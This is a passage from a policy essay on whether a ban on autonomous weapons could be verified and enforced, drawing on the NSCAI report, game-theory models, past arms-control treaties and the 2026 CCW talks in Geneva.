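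The records could also show that an operator pressed a button, but not whether she had studied the target or just accepted the computer's suggestion. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on machine recognition. That rule is stricter than any in the Pentagon's directive, and no hash can show that a commander followed it. If an operator tells a drone to destroy any tank in a valley, the record will contain a genuine human order, even though the drone selects the target autonomously.

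Undeclared weapons are a bigger gap, because a drone that a country never registered has no glass box, and the country can deny having fired it. A registered drone could have a hidden autonomous mode and still pass every inspection for years, as long as its crews flew it by remote control. The country could turn the mode on when a war started, which is when inspectors would find it hardest to visit.

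Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing in autonomous mode, and that a state could not easily hide a large program. That is plausible for swarms built to attack warships but less convincing for small drones. The NSCAI commissioners expected people to build makeshift autonomous weapons mainly from commercial parts. Seen from a satellite, a test of target selection may also look much like a test of permitted functions such as navigation.

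The scheme could therefore help to establish what happened in a disputed strike, but it could not show that a country had no autonomous weapons. The 2013 proposal describes itself as a "conceptual sketch". It says that its measures would be sufficient for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people and nonstrategic military targets, but that strategic weapons might need stronger ones. Gubrud was more confident a year later, when he wrote with Altmann that records, routine inspections and national intelligence together should make cheating not worth the risk for any state. This assumes that governments will demand inspections when they suspect a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no state had ever carried one out, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

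### Newer research on verification

Much of the recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the training and use of large AI models, and only some of it applies to weapons. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools were not yet feasible, but that physical access, such as data center inspections, could often make up for this. A large data center is hard to hide, but an armed drone carries its computer on board and may fit in a garage, so inspectors could miss it more easily.

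Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a state show that a weapon ran an approved program without revealing the program, but they are slow to produce. In an experiment cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a powerful data-center chip took 803 seconds to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had carried out a single computation correctly. A drone's targeting software could be far smaller, and the state could produce the proof after the mission. But inspectors would still have to make sure that the drone carried no second program that could also fire.

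*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a Department of Energy national laboratory set up a verification project, much as the commission had proposed, though for limits on powerful AI in general. The commission's technical judgment has held up fairly well. Nobody has shown how to prove that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode, and the most detailed plan for checking strikes is still the 2013 sketch.

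### Does "unverifiable" mean "inadvisable"?

How hard a treaty is to verify depends partly on what it prohibits. Gubrud and Altmann point out that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check, because inspectors could see that a vehicle had no room for a crew. But it would also outlaw the remotely piloted drones that many armies depend on. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would allow those drones, so inspectors would have to look for differences in software.

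The NSCAI commissioners left room for later limits that "could be verifiable", so their objection applies only to a broad ban under present conditions. The objection would weaken if the research they asked for succeeded.

A lack of verification is also not enough to make a treaty a bad idea. A government has to believe that a cheat would gain something important, or that obeying the rule would hurt its own forces too much. Otherwise an unverifiable treaty may do some good and little harm. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspection system.

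The NSCAI itself recommended a pledge that could not be verified. It wanted the United States to promise publicly that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia, China and other nuclear powers to do the same. The commissioners thought such pledges could make a crisis less dangerous, because a country that trusts its rivals to keep people in charge has less reason to automate its own launch decisions. They recommended this even though Russia had reportedly once installed a system to automate launch authorization, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that Beijing would make an equivalent pledge. If neither country agreed, the commissioners wanted Washington to lead an international campaign condemning their refusal. In September 2025 an international panel of experts on military AI also urged that AI never be able to authorize a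 nuclear strike, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI.

Neither the nuclear pledge nor a ban could be verified, but the commissioners could consistently support the pledge and oppose a ban. With a ban, the United States would give up more and rivals would have more to gain by cheating. The pledge repeated existing American policy, so the United States would lose nothing even if Russia lied, whereas a ban would take away weapons that the Pentagon already has or wants to build. Rivals also have their own reasons to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war, but an autonomous drone that works well could help them win a battle.

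## Would adversaries ignore a ban, and would those who obeyed it lose?

The AI commission (NSCAI) thought a ban would hurt the United States even apart from the problem of checking compliance. It wrote that Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", while law-abiding countries would feel the pressure and America's allies could split. Klare (2021), an arms control specialist, summarized this view in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* as a treaty having "zero impact" on adversaries, which is a little stronger than the commission's "likely".

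Just before this passage, the commissioners gave their evidence about Russia and China. Russia had sent uncrewed ground vehicles with limited autonomy to Syria, where they performed poorly. China was exporting armed drones, including the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer, Ziyan, advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously. Neither government had published anything like Directive 3000.09. The commissioners said that any Russian or Chinese procedures for testing and approving such weapons were secret, "if they exist at all".

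All of this is reason to worry about how the two countries will use autonomous weapons, but none of it involved breaking a promise about them. No treaty prohibited the vehicles in Syria, and Ziyan was openly advertising its drone. The United States was also developing autonomous weapons, and the commission did not take that as a sign that Washington would cheat.

Russia's record on other treaties is better evidence. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after concluding that Russia had deployed a cruise missile the treaty prohibited. Britain blamed Russia, a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Russia denied both charges, and neither case is evidence of how China would respond to a ban.

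### Refusing to join, or joining and cheating

A rival can undermine a ban by staying out of it, or by signing it and secretly building the weapons. Other governments can do more about a refusal to join because they can see it. They can stay out too, or write the treaty so that it binds nobody until particular rivals have joined. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. This protects each of them from being bound alone, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty, which still has not taken effect.

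Cheating is more dangerous, since the countries that comply may not find out until a war starts. Inspections or good intelligence could reveal it earlier, so this part of the commission's case depends heavily on its doubts about verification.

So far Russia has mostly refused to agree to a ban. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute, the UN expert talks of 2021 failed largely because Russia, India and Cuba opposed most of the draft text. A government that thought it could sign a ban and ignore it without consequences would have less reason to fight the wording year after year. But Russia may want to avoid the embarrassment of getting caught, or to stop other countries from setting a standard, so its resistance does not prove that it would obey a ban it signed.

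The claim that law-abiding countries would lose also depends on whether the United States joins. A treaty binds only its members, so if the United States stayed out, it would keep its weapons and face mainly political pressure and friction with allies. American officials have continued to argue that compliance would be unequal. Breaking Defense (2023) summarized the State Department's fear that a treaty would hold back useful technology in "those countries that actually comply".

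### When does restraint pay?

A simple game helps show what the two camps disagree about. Two states each decide whether to build autonomous weapons or refrain. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better for the state making the choice.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It builds, its rival refrains | 4 | 3 |
| Both refrain | 3 | 4 |
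| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| It refrains, its rival builds | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by building autonomous weapons whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival refrains, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had refrained. Signing a treaty does not help by itself, because each state gains by breaking it.

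The stag hunt swaps the 4 and the 3. A state might prefer mutual restraint to having the weapons alone if it fears accidents, for example, or expects the technology to spread to terrorists. Its best choice then depends on how far it trusts its rival. Let *p* be the chance that the rival complies:

- Refraining is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*.
- Building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 2 + *p*.

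Refraining is better when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is more than one half. If the rival has a 70 percent chance of complying, refraining is worth 3.1 and building 2.7. The state needs more trust if refraining while the rival builds is more dangerous. If that outcome is worth 0 instead of 1, *p* has to exceed two thirds.

Inspections could make complying the better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that when a state is caught cheating, its rival soon builds the weapons too, so the cheater ends up with 2 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2*d* on average, where *d* is the chance of getting caught. Complying is worth 3, so it is better than cheating once *d* is more than one half. This assumes the rival can catch up before the cheater wins a war, which may be optimistic for software that a country can copy to thousands of drones overnight.

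The NSCAI commissioners used the same theory to defend their nuclear pledge. They called the situation "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but they argued that a country is more restrained when it trusts its rival to be restrained, which describes a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that expects its rival to refrain still gains by building.

For autonomous weapons in general, the commission's pessimism makes sense if Russia or China faces a prisoner's dilemma. Such a rival would build the weapons regardless of what others did, so the United States would do better to build them too, even if it preferred mutual restraint. Work described a similar danger when he asked about competitors who "go to Terminators". Stuart Russell's fear of terrorists with cheap swarms fits the stag hunt better, because a great power has little to gain from weapons that small groups could easily copy.

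The answer can also depend on the weapon. A missile that finds warships despite heavy jamming could decide a naval battle, while a drone that hunts individual people may add less to a strong army's power and be more useful to terrorists. A state could sensibly reject a ban on the missile and support one on the drone.

### Germ weapons, blinding lasers and landmines

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, and Megan Lamberth compared many past attempts at arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022). They found that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether it is workable. States are more willing to give up a weapon that seems horrible and has little military value. A limit is more workable if it draws a clear line, if states can comply and check that others do, and if only a few countries need to agree.

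The Soviet biological weapons program is the best historical example for the commission's side. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for almost two decades, greatly expanding a secret program that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the program, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

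The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, cites the same convention to support its case in its *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024). The guide argues that rivals can negotiate during periods of tension, as they did when they agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. Those treaties do show that rivals can negotiate, but the biological convention is a poor example of rivals complying with what they agreed.

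Still, it is hard to show that the United States lost much by obeying the treaty. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the weapons were unreliable and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union gained a dangerous arsenal but never used it against the United States. Autonomous weapons are different because armies could use them every day in a conventional war, where a nuclear threat is much less credible.

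The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, a protocol to the CCW, has held much better. Russia, China and the United States all belong to it. China had been marketing a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the Pentagon had been developing laser weapons of its own, so the ban affected real programs. But the protocol prohibits only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle an enemy. They gave up little that they needed, so the ban's success does not show that states would give up weapons they expect to win battles with.

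The 1997 landmine treaty is the best test of what happens when a rival refuses to join. Russia, China and the United States stayed out, but most other countries joined, and members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia laid antipersonnel mines on a huge scale. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their governments argued that they could not safely give up a defensive weapon that Russia was using. Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for that.

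These countries' withdrawal fits the commission's argument, but they left openly, with six months' notice and before anyone had attacked them. An exit clause like this limits how much a law-abiding country loses when the danger grows. It helps less if the banned weapon takes years to develop. Mines are simple to make, but an army that had spent a decade without autonomous weapons might lack the software, test data and trained crews to start using them quickly.

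Campaigners reply that a treaty also affects countries outside it, by making a weapon shameful to use and harder to buy. American behavior on landmines offers some support. The United States never joined the treaty, but its forces have hardly used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and for years Washington presented its policy as moving toward the treaty's goals. But the Biden administration sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024 and, more importantly, shame did not restrain Russia. Yet the commission itself assumed pressure could have some effect on Moscow and Beijing, because it wanted a campaign to condemn them if they refused the nuclear pledge.

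A ban on all autonomous weapons does poorly on Scharre and Lamberth's criteria because the weapons are useful, many countries can build them, and inspectors cannot easily tell them apart from remotely piloted ones. A ban only on autonomous weapons that target people would be clearer and would require armies to give up less military capability, but much of the difficulty of verifying compliance would remain.

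### Autonomy in Ukraine and China's narrow definition

The war in Ukraine suggests that autonomy has military value. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and both have responded with drones that lock onto a target the pilot has chosen and complete the attack after losing contact. These drones are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Some may be more autonomous than that. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had carried out a few attacks without human oversight, and in 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, as able to search for and select targets by itself. Neither claim is conclusive, because one comes from a manufacturer and the other from Russia's enemy.

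Russia and Ukraine broke no ban on autonomy by doing this, since none existed. Their conduct suggests that an army under pressure will automate if automation helps it fight, which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Yet a country can want a weapon while its enemy has it and still prefer that neither side had it. Ukraine was among the states willing to accept a new protocol in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

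The same report put China among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. China had told the CCW in 2018 that it favored banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. But the definition it proposed that year covered only weapons that met several conditions, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they could learn on their own in ways humans did not expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could sign a ban on it, obey it fully and keep its military programs.

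This is a different problem from the one the commission described. A Chinese promise could be sincere and still restrain very little. Inspectors would find no violation, so the remedy would be to negotiate a better definition. China also made one of the promises the commission wanted in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

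### What Washington argued in November 2026

The American case against a treaty now relies on other arguments. On November 4, 2026, the United States submitted a working paper to the CCW that proposed five more years of expert work on a nonbinding instrument. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the United States argued in the paper that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. It also argued that governments could update nonbinding rules faster as technology changed, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

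None of the passages that Edwards quotes or summarizes mentions cheating. The closest is a warning that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, with some rules applying only to countries that had ratified it, but that concerns states that refuse to join. The claim that autonomy can protect civilians is much closer to Work's 2021 paper than to the commission's warning about empty promises, and it would apply even if Russia and China complied fully with a ban.

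Human Rights Watch reported in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that Russia and the United States were among the states that had weakened the experts' September report. The final version dropped references to designing and developing weapons, and to making them predictable and traceable. A traceability rule could have encouraged states to keep the kind of records needed for verification. It is awkward to oppose a treaty as unverifiable while helping to remove this language, even if the United States had other reasons for removing it.

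### The Geneva conference

On October 29, 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, gives the result as 163 in favor, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted no, but China did not. The United States thus sided with Russia and against most of its allies, whereas the commission had expected a treaty to set law-abiding democracies against Russia and China.

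The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Early in the week, most states backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, Russia and the United States then weakened the wording. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the text no longer included a promise of a treaty, only of negotiations on "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were removed. Under the CCW's consensus rule, either Russia or the United States can still block a binding result later.

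According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling while American delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept. In September, Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the US position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington had approached at least six governments for support.

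The commission's warning about divided allies has also partly come true without a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) reports that in October, France, Germany and Italy joined about 50 states that asked for a strict mandate to negotiate, while Britain stayed out. The later Guardian account listed France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law, so their final position is unclear. If some allies eventually join a treaty that the United States rejects, the 2008 convention on cluster munitions offers a precedent for working together. It lets its members join military operations with countries outside the convention, although they still may not use the banned weapons themselves.

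Campaigners now want to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, in a forum where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Neither country would be likely to join that treaty, so states refusing to join would be a more immediate problem than members breaking it.

According to Bot Mutiny, the United States said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the conference, but it remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. "Human control" could mean that a person approves each target, or that a person launches a weapon and lets it choose the target.
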